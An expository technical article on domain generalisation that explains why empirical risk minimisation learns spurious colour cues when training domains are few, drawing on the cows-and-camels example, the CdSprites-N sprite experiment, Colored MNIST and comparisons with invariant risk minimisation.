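# Domain generalisation with spurious colour cues: why empirical risk minimisation fails when training domains are few

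## Training on several domains and testing on a new one

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source it was not trained on. The sources may be hospitals, countries, cameras or styles of drawing. Ordinary training often fails at this, and the usual example is a classifier that tells cows from camels.

Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on such photographs can score very well and still fail on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment. The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a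 commercial image tagger on three photographs of cows. The tagger returned "cow" with confidence 0.99 for the one taken in an alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of the two taken at the seaside.

Three photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also measured the effect in the same paper. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, each fixed in one place, and tested it at those ten places and at nine others. The error rate was 19% at the familiar places and 41% at the new ones, even though the region and the kinds of animals were the same. Cropping each picture to the animal removed most of the background and lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new places was still more than double the rate at the familiar ones.

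### Domains and features

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution of inputs and labels, such as one camera, one hospital or one country's photographs. Some papers call it an "environment". *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes each training domain as a set of independent draws from its own probability distribution over input-label pairs. The test domain is another distribution, and the learner gets no data from it. (If the learner gets unlabelled test inputs, the problem is easier and is called domain adaptation.) Without any test data, the learner has to assume that some relation between inputs and labels carries over from the training domains to the new one.

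An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every domain. The shape of a cow is a likely example. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training domains but not reliably elsewhere, and grass is a likely example. In an illustration from Arjovsky and colleagues, perhaps 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The difference suggests that grass is an unreliable cue. If the proportion were 90% in both countries, the training data would not reveal this, but grass would still be spurious, because an invariant feature must keep the same relation to the label even in domains that nobody has sampled.

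Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, draw the same distinction but start from the classifier. They take the one with the lowest worst-case error over all admissible domains, call the features it uses invariant, and call the rest spurious. The distinction therefore depends on which domains are admissible. For example, background colour is a good cue for a farm camera that will only ever point at one pasture and one sand pit.

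A domain label records which domain a training example came from, and pooled data are the training examples of all domains put together. Domain labels are easy to lose without noticing. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling also discarded the information about what stays constant from writer to writer.

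### The objective and its guarantee

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, sets out the idea: the learner wants a low expected loss over the true distribution, cannot compute it, and so minimises the average loss over the examples it has. With several domains the objective is an average of per-domain losses:

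$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i^d),\,y_i^d\big)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of domains, $n_d$ the number of examples in domain $d$, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss on one example. The bracket is the average loss within one domain. If all the domains are the same size, $\hat{R}$ equals the average loss over the pooled data; if they differ, plain pooling gives the bigger domains more weight. In the equal-size case, randomly reassigning the domain labels while keeping the sizes fixed would not change $\hat{R}$ for any $\theta$, so ERM does not use any information they might carry about which features are stable.

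ERM does come with a guarantee. Vapnik assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution. For a two-class problem with $m$ examples, the following then holds with probability at least $1-\eta$, for every classifier in the class at once:

$$\text{true error} < \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln\frac{2m}{h}+1\right)-\ln\eta}{m}}$$

The number $h$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way. As $m$ grows relative to $h$, the square root shrinks towards zero, and a low training error implies a low true error.

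The bound applies to "true error", which means error on fresh draws from the same distribution as the training data. If the pooled data come from ten countries, that distribution is a mixture of the ten, so the bound covers a new photograph from one of them but not a photograph from an eleventh.

In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) built a small example in which the gap between training and test accuracy is easy to compute. Every input consists of four binary features. The invariant feature predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every domain. Each of the other three is predictive in only one domain, one for each of the two training domains and one for the test domain. A rule that answers "1" whenever either of the two training-domain features is on gets 97% of the training data right, so ERM prefers it to the invariant rule. In the test domain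 both of those features are off, and the rule's accuracy drops to 57%. Collecting more examples from the two training domains would not help, because the rule would still be more accurate there than the invariant one.

Theorists have also proved bounds for new domains, but these include an extra term. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026), this term measures the distance between the training distributions and the test distribution, and no amount of training data reduces it. If every background in the new domain has a colour that no training domain contains, the two sets of possible pictures do not overlap and the distance is at its maximum. The extra term alone is then more than twice the largest loss that a prediction can incur, so the bound is useless, although still true.

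### When several classifiers have the same training loss

In the example by Shi and colleagues, the spurious rule does better on the training data than the invariant rule. In the cows and camels example, the more interesting case is when the two rules do equally well.

In a simpler version of the problem, every cow in country A stands on green grass and every camel on beige sand. In country B, every cow stands on white snow and every camel on red earth. A classifier that uses the animal's shape makes no training errors. Neither does a colour table, a list of rules that ignores the animal: green means cow, beige means camel, white means cow, red means camel. A flexible enough network can implement either solution and bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so $\hat{R}$ is no basis for choosing between them. In country C, the cows stand on grey rock. The shape classifier still labels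 them correctly, but the colour table has no rule for grey.

Holding back data for validation does not expose the problem, because held-out photographs from countries A and B have the same four backgrounds. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. They retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. Held-out scores stayed about the same, but behaviour on purpose-built stress tests varied from run to run. They distinguish this from what they call structural failure, where the spurious feature improves accuracy on the training distribution, as in the four-feature example.

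The network and its training algorithm probably favour colour over shape when both fit the training data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues describe the choice among tied predictors as arbitrary, but if it were a coin toss here, about half of all training runs would produce the shape classifier, and the failure in the cow example would be bad luck. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes background colour as "a very easy signal to use", and the general tendency to learn the simplest feature that fits the data is called simplicity bias. Ease of learning may not be the whole explanation, since Nagarajan and colleagues found that ERM relies on the spurious feature even in tasks where the invariant feature is simple and predicts the label perfectly.

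### Three meanings of "more data"

The natural response is to collect more data, which can mean more examples, more domains, or domains that differ more from each other. Experiments often change two of these at once.

More examples from countries A and B do not break the tie, because the colour table fits a million photographs as perfectly as a thousand. Beery and colleagues found a similar effect with wildlife cameras. When they trained on a quarter, half and all of the images from each training location, accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%.

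Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study a learner that receives a random sample of domains from a large family. They ask how many domains the learner needs to find a classifier whose error stays below a set threshold on nearly every domain in the family. They call this number the domain sample complexity. It counts domains, whereas sample complexity in ordinary learning theory counts data points. In the cow example, each new country with its own two backgrounds adds two entries to the colour table, so a table for $N$ countries has $2N$ entries, while the shape rule stays the same size. Nagarajan and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks have only three or four training domains, which they consider too few to represent any wider population.

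Raising $N$ may not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that randomly splitting one large dataset produces two subsets with the same distribution, which doubles the number of domains but gives the learner nothing new. The split adds no domain diversity, the degree to which the relation between the spurious feature and the label differs across the training domains. One well-chosen domain can help more than many copies. For example, if country A still has cows on grass and camels on sand, we can add an equally large country where the backgrounds are swapped. Green then goes with "cow" exactly half the time in the pooled data, so colour alone predicts the label no better than guessing.

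*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) reports tests with one, two, three and six training domains, in which the gap between test error and training error usually narrowed as the number rose. But the six-domain test used only three real domains, supplemented with mixtures made by blending the image statistics of pairs of them. Beery and colleagues trained on one to ten real camera locations and found that performance at new locations hardly changed beyond two. They expected the gap to narrow only with far more than ten locations.

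The three quantities also interact. According to Zheng's analysis, the number of examples needed per domain falls as the number of domains rises, down to a minimum that extra domains cannot reduce. Zheng also cites earlier work with Teng in which a few training domains suffice if they differ enough from one another. This is compatible with a remark by Dwork and colleagues that few domains suffice when all of them are very similar, because they mean a family in which all the domains are alike, including future test domains. Where the test domain may be quite unlike anything in training, variety among the training domains is what rules out the colour table.

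### When does ERM find the invariant feature?

ERM can still be competitive with methods designed for domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare it with eight such algorithms, and with careful tuning ERM did as well as the best of them. Scale alone has not solved the problem either. CLIP is an image model normally trained on all kinds of pictures from the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes training it only on natural photographs or only on drawings and other renditions. Its ability to generalise between the two fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of labelled photographs.

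Theoretical work often deals with this difficulty by assuming that there are enough training domains and that they vary enough, a condition that *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) dismisses as impractical. Whether it is impractical depends on how many domains ERM needs to learn the invariant feature rather than a separate colour rule for each domain. Shi and colleagues tested this in a simple setting with coloured squares and ovals. ERM stayed near chance with up to about 20 domains and learned shape only with about 40.

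## The coloured-sprite experiment

Shi and colleagues call their dataset CdSprites-N, where N is the number of training domains. As with the cows in countries A and B, shape and colour each fit the training data perfectly, and the test images show which of the two a network has learned. They expected networks to learn colour when N is small, because earlier research had found that image classifiers tend to rely on texture.

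### How the dataset works

The images come from *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a computer-generated collection for research on unsupervised learning (learning without labels). Each image contains one white sprite, either a square, an oval or a heart. TensorFlow's catalogue entry lists six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis. Every combination occurs exactly once, so there are 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 245,760 images of each shape.

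Shi and colleagues remove the hearts and make N copies of the squares and ovals. Each copy is one domain and has its own two colours, one for all its squares and one for all its ovals. The task is to name the shape. For the test set, they make another copy and give each sprite a colour drawn at random from the 2N training colours.

With N = 5 there are ten colours. The training data might look like this (the first pair is from Shi and colleagues, the others are made up):

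| Domain | Squares | Ovals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pink | purple |
| 2 | red | green |
| 3 | yellow | blue |
| 4 | orange | cyan |
| 5 | white | brown |

The colour table for these data has ten entries (pink means square, purple means oval, and so on) and classifies every training image correctly. In the test, a square can have any of the ten colours. The table classifies it correctly only if it is pink, red, yellow, orange or white. Ovals are classified correctly only in the other five colours, so the expected test accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A network that uses shape gets 100% in both training and test.

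The colour table's expected test accuracy is N/2N = 50% for any number of domains N, because half of the 2N colours always belong to squares. If a network's test accuracy rises well above 50% as N grows, a larger colour table cannot explain the rise, so the network must be using shape for at least some of the images.

### What happened as N grew

Shi and colleagues trained the same network from scratch with N between 5 and 50 and averaged the results over five runs. The paper's official code repository, YugeTen's *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalisation*, provides datasets for every fifth value of N in that range. Training accuracy was 100% at every N. With ERM, test accuracy stayed close to 50% up to N = 20 and reached 95% only at N = 40 and above.

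They also trained the network with gradient matching, which uses domain labels to favour weight updates that help in several domains at once. Test accuracy with this method was over 90% from N = 10 and near 100% from N = 20. This shows that at N = 20 the network could represent the shape rule and the training images contained enough information to learn it, but ERM found a different solution.

"Close to 50%" might suggest that the ERM networks were guessing, but they were probably making a systematic error. On average, half of the test sprites have a colour that their own shape had in training, such as a pink square. The other half have a colour that belonged to the other shape, such as a pink oval. If $A_{\text{match}}$ and $A_{\text{clash}}$ are the accuracies on the two halves, then

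$$\text{test accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{match}} + \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{clash}}$$

The matching sprites look just like training images, and are identical to them if the copies are exact. A network with 100% training accuracy should therefore get nearly all of them right, so $A_{\text{match}}$ is about 1. An overall accuracy of 50% then means that $A_{\text{clash}}$ is about 0, so the network calls almost every pink oval a square. By the same calculation, an overall accuracy of 95% means that it gets about 90% of the clashing sprites right. These are inferences, because Shi and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, but separate accuracies for the two halves would be easy to compute.

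The result at N = 40 is more surprising because the colour table, which now has 80 entries, still fits every training image. The extra domains must therefore have changed which of the two solutions training tends to reach.

The averages do not show how sudden this change is. Between N = 20 and N = 40, a mean of 75% could come from five networks that each use shape for about half the clashing sprites, or from a mix of networks that learned only colour and networks that learned only shape. In the second case, somebody who trains a single network could get either kind.

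### Domains, colours and images

ERM ignores domain labels, so for N domains it trains on a single pool of squares in N colours and ovals in N other colours. Its objective with 20 domains of two colours each is the same as it would be if those images formed a single domain with 40 colours. The threshold for ERM is therefore somewhere between 40 and 80 colours. It is not obvious how to translate this into a number of hospitals or countries, because a real domain usually brings more than two new values of a spurious feature, and some of those values recur in other domains.

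The number of images probably also grows with N, because each domain is a copy of the same set of sprites. Going from 5 to 40 domains should produce eight times as many images. If each copy contains all 491,520 squares and ovals in dSprites, the total rises from about 2.5 million to about 19.7 million. Shi and colleagues do not say how many images they used per domain and do not report a run that holds the total fixed while N changes, so the ERM curve could reflect the quantity of data as well as the number of domains.

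The number of images alone seems an unlikely explanation, though. The new images are recoloured versions of existing sprites and add no new sizes, rotations or positions. If each domain has a complete copy of the sprites, every combination of sprite and colour is already in the data at N = 5, so no more distinct images can be collected. Longer training could still matter, because a network that makes a fixed number of passes through the data gets eight times as many weight updates at N = 40 as at N = 5. Shi and colleagues trained ERM until convergence in a separate analysis at N = 15, and if they did the same throughout, the extra updates should not matter much. An easy, direct check would be to draw one-eighth of the sprites for each of 40 domains and compare the result with that from the full data at N = 5.

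Copying the sprites into every domain also makes the task easier than it would be with most natural data. A square of a given size, rotation and position appears once in every domain, each time in a new colour and always with the label "square". At N = 40, the training set therefore contains 40 versions of each image that differ only in colour. The network is not told which images belong together, but these versions provide unusually clear evidence that colour does not affect the label. Photographs of cows in different countries show different animals, in different poses and light, so in this respect the threshold of about 40 domains may be too low for photographs.

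### The palette and the network

Shi and colleagues do not specify in the paper or its appendices which colours they used, and the threshold could depend heavily on them. At least two kinds of palette fit the description of CdSprites-N. In one, the colours are evenly spaced around a colour wheel and alternate between squares and ovals. Neighbouring colours are then 36 degrees apart at N = 5, 9 degrees at N = 20 and 4.5 degrees at N = 40, so a colour table needs finer distinctions as N grows. In the other, all the squares have warm colours and all the ovals have cool ones. The single rule "warm means square" would then fit the training data at any N, and ERM might never need to learn shape.

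Shi and colleagues also give no architecture, learning rate or batch size for CdSprites-N; their tables of settings cover only the natural datasets they tested. They do not explain how they chose the settings for ERM either, which matters because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed that careful tuning can make ERM look much better against its rivals. The instructions in YugeTen's repository do not give these details, but the released images and code should allow anyone to recover the palette and the network.

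No one appears to have independently replicated the ERM curve. The version of the paper in the proceedings of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, repeats the original result. For now, the numbers 20 and 40 describe one network on one palette. The broader pattern, in which ERM fails with few domains and succeeds with many, is more likely to hold elsewhere than the exact numbers.

### Known colours in new combinations

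Every sprite in the CdSprites-N test has a colour that appeared in training, unlike the grey rock in country C. Only the pairing of colour with shape is different.

When a network fails on a colour that was absent from training, the unfamiliar colour may have caused the error even if the network normally uses shape. This experiment rules out that explanation because the test colours and shapes both appear in training. A network that labels a pink oval "square" was trained on many pink sprites and many ovals, and it has followed the colour.

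Success in the test does not show that a network can recognise shapes in new colours. A network with 95% accuracy at N = 40 has learned to recognise shapes in 80 particular colours. It would probably recognise a square in an 81st, especially if that colour lies between familiar ones, but Shi and colleagues did not test this. They could have done so with a second test set that used colours held back from training.

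The test set also stays equally similar to the training data as N grows, because half of the test sprites always have a colour-shape combination that occurs in training. The improvement between N = 20 and N = 40 therefore cannot come from greater similarity between the two sets, which is a common reason why more domains help with natural data.

### Is shape still in the network?

A network that classifies by colour may still have learned something about shape. In an image classifier, a series of layers turns the image into a list of numbers, called the representation, and a last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those numbers. If the representation contains both colour and shape but the last layer puts all its weight on colour, retraining the last layer would be enough. If the representation does not contain shape, the earlier layers have to change too.

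*How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) tests this with a variant of the coloured sprites that has three shapes (squares, ovals and hearts) and no separate domains. A correlation coefficient $r$ sets how closely colour follows shape. At $r = 1$ every shape has exactly one colour, for example purple for ovals, and at $r = 0$ the colours are random. Chance accuracy is 33.3%, which is also the expected score at $r = 0$ of a table that predicts shape from colour alone.

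They first trained a network at a given $r$. Then they froze everything except the last layer and trained a new last layer on images in which colour and shape were unrelated. Finally they measured how well the network could name shapes in other images of that kind. They repeated this for three families of training method, with five random seeds each:

- Supervised learning is ordinary training with labels, as in ERM.
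- Self-supervised learning uses no labels. The network sees two altered versions of the same image and learns to give them similar or matching representations.
- An autoencoder also uses no labels. It compresses the image into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them.

The accuracies for shape after training at $r = 1$ were as follows. The figures for the original last layer are the accuracy after retraining minus the reported gain.

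| Training method | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 33.3% | 44.0% |
| Autoencoders (average of three) | 33.4% | 52.5% |
| Self-supervised (average of three) | 33.4% | 82.7% |

With the original last layer, all three families performed at chance. Learning without labels did not prevent this, because the last layer was still trained on images in which colour and shape were perfectly correlated, and it relied on colour. Retraining the last layer recovered most of the shape information from the self-supervised networks, with results for the three methods ranging from 69.2% for SimSiam to 91.1% for BYOL, but it recovered little from the supervised network. All the methods still classified colour almost perfectly.

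Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. A supervised network needs only enough information to predict the label, and colour is enough. A self-supervised network has to capture what two altered versions of an image have in common. Here the alterations were random crops and flips, which preserve a sprite's colour and usually much of its outline. The standard alterations also include colour distortion, which would have encouraged the network to rely on shape, but the follow-up left it out for the sprites, so it can't explain the advantage of self-supervised learning in this experiment.

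The 44.0% for supervised learning does not prove that the network had discarded shape, because a last layer can use only information that a weighted sum can extract. An autoencoder has to preserve something about a sprite's outline to redraw it, yet the autoencoders scored only about 50% at every value of $r$, even when colour was no guide to shape. Their representations probably contained shape in a form that a single layer could not read, and the same could be true of part of the supervised network's representation. However, a network with random weights might also achieve some of the gain from 33.3% to 44.0%, and the follow-up has no such network for comparison.

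A second artificial dataset gave a similar result. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a plane. After retraining on random pairs, the supervised network identified the photographs with 51.5% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The autoencoders reached 79.9% and the self-supervised networks 86.1%. In both datasets, supervised training on an easy, perfectly predictive cue left the network with little usable information about the harder feature.

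The gap was much smaller with natural images. On tissue scans from hospitals that were not in the training data, the supervised network detected tumours with 86.8% accuracy after retraining, against 89.8% for the self-supervised networks. When Shi and colleagues picked the training scans so that each hospital supplied only one of the two labels, these figures fell to 73.4% and 80.9%. On satellite images, the supervised network scored 35.6% in the worst region, against 29.6% for the self-supervised networks. It lost this lead only when the researchers tied regions to labels in the same way, which lowered the scores to 25.7% and 26.9%. A perfect link between domain and label hurt the supervised network on both kinds of image, but it removed nearly all the useful information only with the sprites.

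Retraining the last layer is useful as a diagnosis but does not solve domain generalisation, because it requires labelled images without the spurious link, which a learner in that setting does not have. For the satellite and tissue images, the follow-up used 10% of the test data for this retraining.

The follow-up also does not vary the number of domains. At $r = 1$ each shape has a single colour, as in CdSprites-N with N = 1. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the representation gradually comes to encode shape between N = 20 and N = 40, or whether it already encodes shape at smaller N but the last layer does not use it. Retraining the last layer of the original ERM networks at each N would distinguish these possibilities.

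The experiment shows how much depends on the colour cue being perfect. When Shi and colleagues trained the supervised network at $r$ = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, a new last layer recovered shape perfectly. At these values some sprites have the "wrong" colour, so predicting from colour alone produces errors on the training data, and the network has to learn shape to avoid them. At $r = 1$, as in every version of CdSprites-N, the network can avoid all training errors without learning shape.

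## Two ways a colour cue can mislead ERM

In CdSprites-N, colour and shape both fit the training labels perfectly, so the ERM objective does not favour either. In other well-known demonstrations of ERM's weakness, colour fits the training labels better than shape does, so the objective favours colour. D'Amour and colleagues would call CdSprites-N a case of underspecification and the others structural failures. The network ends up relying on colour in both cases, but a remedy for one can be useless for the other.

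### When colour predicts better than shape

The standard example is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from the handwritten digits of MNIST. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They prepare each image in three steps:

1. They give it a preliminary label, 0 for a low digit and 1 for a high one.
2. They flip this label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
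3. They colour the digit to match the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the domain. It is 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

Because of the flipped labels, the digit predicts the final label with 75% accuracy in every domain. Colour predicts it with 90% and 80% accuracy in the two training domains, which averages to 85% in the pooled data if the domains are equally large. In the test domain, colour's accuracy is 10%.

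A network could also combine the two cues. To analyse such cases, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces each image to two bits, one for the digit group and one for the colour. The shares below are products of the probabilities above, and a cue is "right" when it agrees with the final label.

| Digit | Colour | Share of pooled training data | Share of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
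| right | right | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| right | wrong | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| wrong | right | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 3.75% | 22.5% |

Colour and digit conflict in the two middle rows. In training, colour is right in nearly two-thirds of these conflicts, so the most accurate rule is to follow colour every time, even for a network that reads every digit perfectly. In the test domain, the digit is right in almost all the conflicts.

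Arjovsky and colleagues trained simple networks with ERM and measured 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. Both are higher than the 85% and 10% expected from a rule that uses colour alone. No rule based on digit group and colour can be expected to exceed 85% in training, so the networks had probably memorised some images. The test result suggests that they did not always follow colour. If they read all digits correctly, 17.1% means that they followed the digit in about 11% of the cases where digit and colour disagreed. The digits were not too hard to learn, since networks trained on greyscale versions reached 73.0% in the test, close to the limit of 75%.

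The 90% swap rate in the test is one possible choice. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the same two training domains to estimate the worst error a classifier could have in any new domain where only the colour assignment changes. The worst-case error was about 95% for ERM and 90% for group DRO, a method that minimises the error on the worst training domain. It was 25% for a greyscale classifier, which is the share of flipped labels.

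The 95% error is higher than the 82.9% in the original test, but the ERM network may be no worse. If a new domain gives every digit the wrong colour, a pure colour rule is always wrong. A network that follows the digit in 11% of conflicts would have an error of about 92% there, so the two results are consistent.

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) built a similar test from intensive-care records. They added a copy of the label to each patient's data as an extra feature, and flipped it at a different rate in each domain. The flip rate averaged 10%, 30% or 50% over the three training domains, and was always 90% in the test domain. The copy is a very accurate cue in training when the average is 10%, but worthless when it is 50%. In their clinical tests, methods designed for domain generalisation improved on ERM only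 when the spurious correlation was strong, and then only slightly.

### A separate cue for each domain

In Colored MNIST the same colour rule works in both training domains. The four-bit example by Shi and colleagues, in which ERM scored 97% in training and 57% in the test, gives each domain a spurious feature of its own. Those figures follow from the three kinds of input in each domain, where the first bit is the invariant one:

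| Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain | Label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | always 0 | 50% |
| 1100 | 1010 | 1001 | always 1 | 40% |
| 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 0 in 70% of cases, 1 in 30% | 10% |

A classifier that follows the first bit makes mistakes only in the last row, where it answers 1 although the label is usually 0. Its accuracy is 50 + 40 + 3 = 93% in every domain. A classifier that answers 1 when the second or third bit is on gets the last row right more often, and its training accuracy is 50 + 40 + 7 = 97%. In the test domain, neither bit is on, so this classifier gets the whole second row wrong and its accuracy falls to 50 + 7 = 57%.

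The outcome depends on the classifier's prediction for the input 1000. The fourth bit is always 0 in training, and the trained ERM model gives it a weight of 0.0, so the model treats the test input 1001 the same as 1000. Predicting 0 for both gains four percentage points in training and loses 36 in the test.

Here the spurious features predict better than the invariant one, rather than equally well, but only when the two spurious bits are used together. On the pooled data, neither spurious bit on its own beats the invariant bit. The second bit alone has 97% accuracy in its own domain and 57% in the other, an average of 77%. Similarly, a colour table needs entries for every domain.

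Adding domains of the same kind would not change which rule has the lowest training error. With 100 training domains and a separate spurious bit for each, a rule that predicts 1 when any of the 100 bits is on still has 97% training accuracy, compared with 93% for the invariant bit. Each spurious bit would be on in only 0.4% of the pooled data, so a network might learn the invariant bit first and do well if training stopped early. Fully minimising the average loss would still lead to the spurious rule.

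### Whether shape carries all the information

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make a related distinction in terms of information. They call the invariant features fully informative if, once we know them, the rest of the input tells us nothing more about the label in any domain. In symbols,

$$Y \perp X \mid \Phi(X)$$

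where $Y$ is the label, $X$ the input and $\Phi(X)$ its invariant features. If the rest of the input does add information in at least one domain, the invariant features are only partially informative.

In Colored MNIST, the digit only partly predicts the final label. A high digit has the final label 1 with probability 75%. In the pooled training data, this probability rises to 94% if the digit is red and falls to 35% if it is green. In the sprites, shape fully determines the label, whatever the colour.

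Fully informative features do not have to predict the label perfectly. Suppose that Arjovsky and colleagues had coloured each digit to match its preliminary label, with the same swap rates, and only then flipped 25% of the labels. The digit would still predict the final label with 75% accuracy. Colour would agree with the final label in only 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5% of the pooled data and would add nothing once the digit was known, so the most accurate rule would be to follow the digit. Label noise alone therefore does not explain why ERM fails on Colored MNIST. The failure also depends on colour being assigned from the label after the noise is added, because colour then carries information about which labels were flipped.

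Which case is more common depends on where the labels come from. Ahuja and colleagues argue that invariant features are fully informative in most datasets labelled by people, because annotators look at the object and ignore the background. They mention blurred images as a rare exception, since an annotator who cannot make out an animal may guess from the grass around it.

Arjovsky and colleagues discuss the same issue in an imaginary conversation between two students. One example is an X-ray labelled from a biopsy. Because the label was not derived from the image, the visible signs of the tumour may not determine it, and other properties of the image could add information. The students also consider the case where some classifier has zero error in every domain. One of them concludes that ERM can then find an invariant solution, but only with data from "lots of environments". This is close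 to what happened with the sprites two years later, although the students do not say how many environments are needed or describe a mechanism.

### When colour and shape tie

Shape and the colour table are not the only solutions that can tie. Ahuja and colleagues show this with a two-bit example based on one by Nagarajan and colleagues. In an equivalent form, shape $s$ and colour $c$ are each either −1 or +1, and the label is always equal to $s$. Colour agrees with shape in more than half of the training examples, at a rate that varies by domain. A linear classifier computes

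$$w_s s + w_c c$$

and answers with the sign of the result. It is right for all four combinations of shape and colour whenever $w_s > |w_c|$. With $w_s = 1$, for example, the classifier makes no training errors at $w_c = 0$, but it makes none at $w_c = 0.9$ either.

More domains of this kind do not help, even infinitely many, because all these classifiers are right whatever the proportions of the four combinations. Relying on colour causes errors only if colour can take new values. At $w_c = 0.9$, an input with $s = 1$ and $c = -3$ gives 1 − 2.7 = −1.7, which has the wrong sign.

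Even more classifiers tie if colour and shape agree in every training example, as they do in a single sprite domain. Only two of the four combinations then occur, and any classifier with $w_s + w_c > 0$ fits both, including one that ignores shape ($w_s = 0$, $w_c = 1$). Even a few examples where colour and shape disagree would rule out this colour-only classifier.

Ahuja and colleagues also prove a result for linear classifiers when the invariant features are fully informative. Under some further conditions, including a clear gap between the classes, ERM succeeds if every combination of invariant and spurious features in a new domain has already occurred in training. It fails if the spurious features can take values that never occurred in training. CdSprites-N lies between the two cases because its test set combines known colours and shapes in new ways, so the theorem would not determine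 whether ERM succeeds there even if the network were linear.

### What could help in each case

When colour predicts better than shape, more examples from the same domains do not help, because they only make colour's advantage more certain. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that ERM stays biased even with infinite data for a family of linear and polynomial models. In the paper's experiments on the original Colored MNIST, ERM did poorly at every data size. More examples also do not help when shape and colour both predict perfectly. They can help when shape predicts perfectly and colour nearly so, because a larger sample contains more examples where the two clash. However, Nagarajan and colleagues found that gradient descent can be extremely slow to remove the weight on colour, so a network may still rely on colour when training stops.

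New domains help with Colored MNIST only if they make colour a worse predictor than the digit. A thousand domains with swap rates between 10% and 20% would leave the pooled accuracy of colour between 80% and 90%. But one extra domain, as large as each of the original two, is enough if its swap rate is above 45%, because the pooled accuracy of colour then falls below the digit's accuracy of 75%.

A published result fits this arithmetic. DomainBed, the test suite by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, holds out each of the three Colored MNIST domains in turn and averages the test accuracies. When the domain with the 90% swap rate is in the training data, colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data, so ERM should learn the digit and score about 75%. When that domain is held out for testing, ERM should score about 10%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53.3%, close to the 52.0% that Shi and colleagues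 report for ERM.

With the sprites, the extra domains only had to break a tie between equally good solutions. That result does not carry over to problems where the spurious feature predicts better than the genuine one. If scanner brand predicts a diagnosis better than the tissue does, and keeps doing so in each new hospital, ERM will still learn to use scanner brand when trained on data from 40 hospitals.

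A different objective can help in both cases, but it may have to be a different one for each. Ahuja and colleagues compared two additions to ERM in their 2021 paper. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses domain labels to look for features that support the same best classifier in every training domain. The other addition, an information bottleneck, penalises the network for keeping more information about the input than it needs. They tested both on the original Colored MNIST and on a version where the digit is fully informative and the link with colour comes from the selection of examples. The test accuracies were:

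| Method | Digit partially informative (original) | Digit fully informative |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.8% | 60.3% |
| ERM with bottleneck | 50.2% | 71.8% |
| IRM | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| IRM with bottleneck | 67.7% | 71.8% |

IRM made a large difference only on the original version, where colour is 90% accurate in one training domain and 80% in the other. This difference shows that colour is an unstable cue. When the digit was fully informative, IRM did hardly better than ERM, and the gain came from the bottleneck.

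IRM also has little basis for rejecting colour when colour predicts the label perfectly in every domain. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a test that resembles the sprites, with two digit labels, two colours for each label, and four training domains, each with one fixed colour per label. IRM did no better than ERM, while a greyscale baseline worked perfectly. If no colour belongs to both labels, this could be because a colour table has zero error in all four domains and so meets IRM's requirement of being the best classifier in each.

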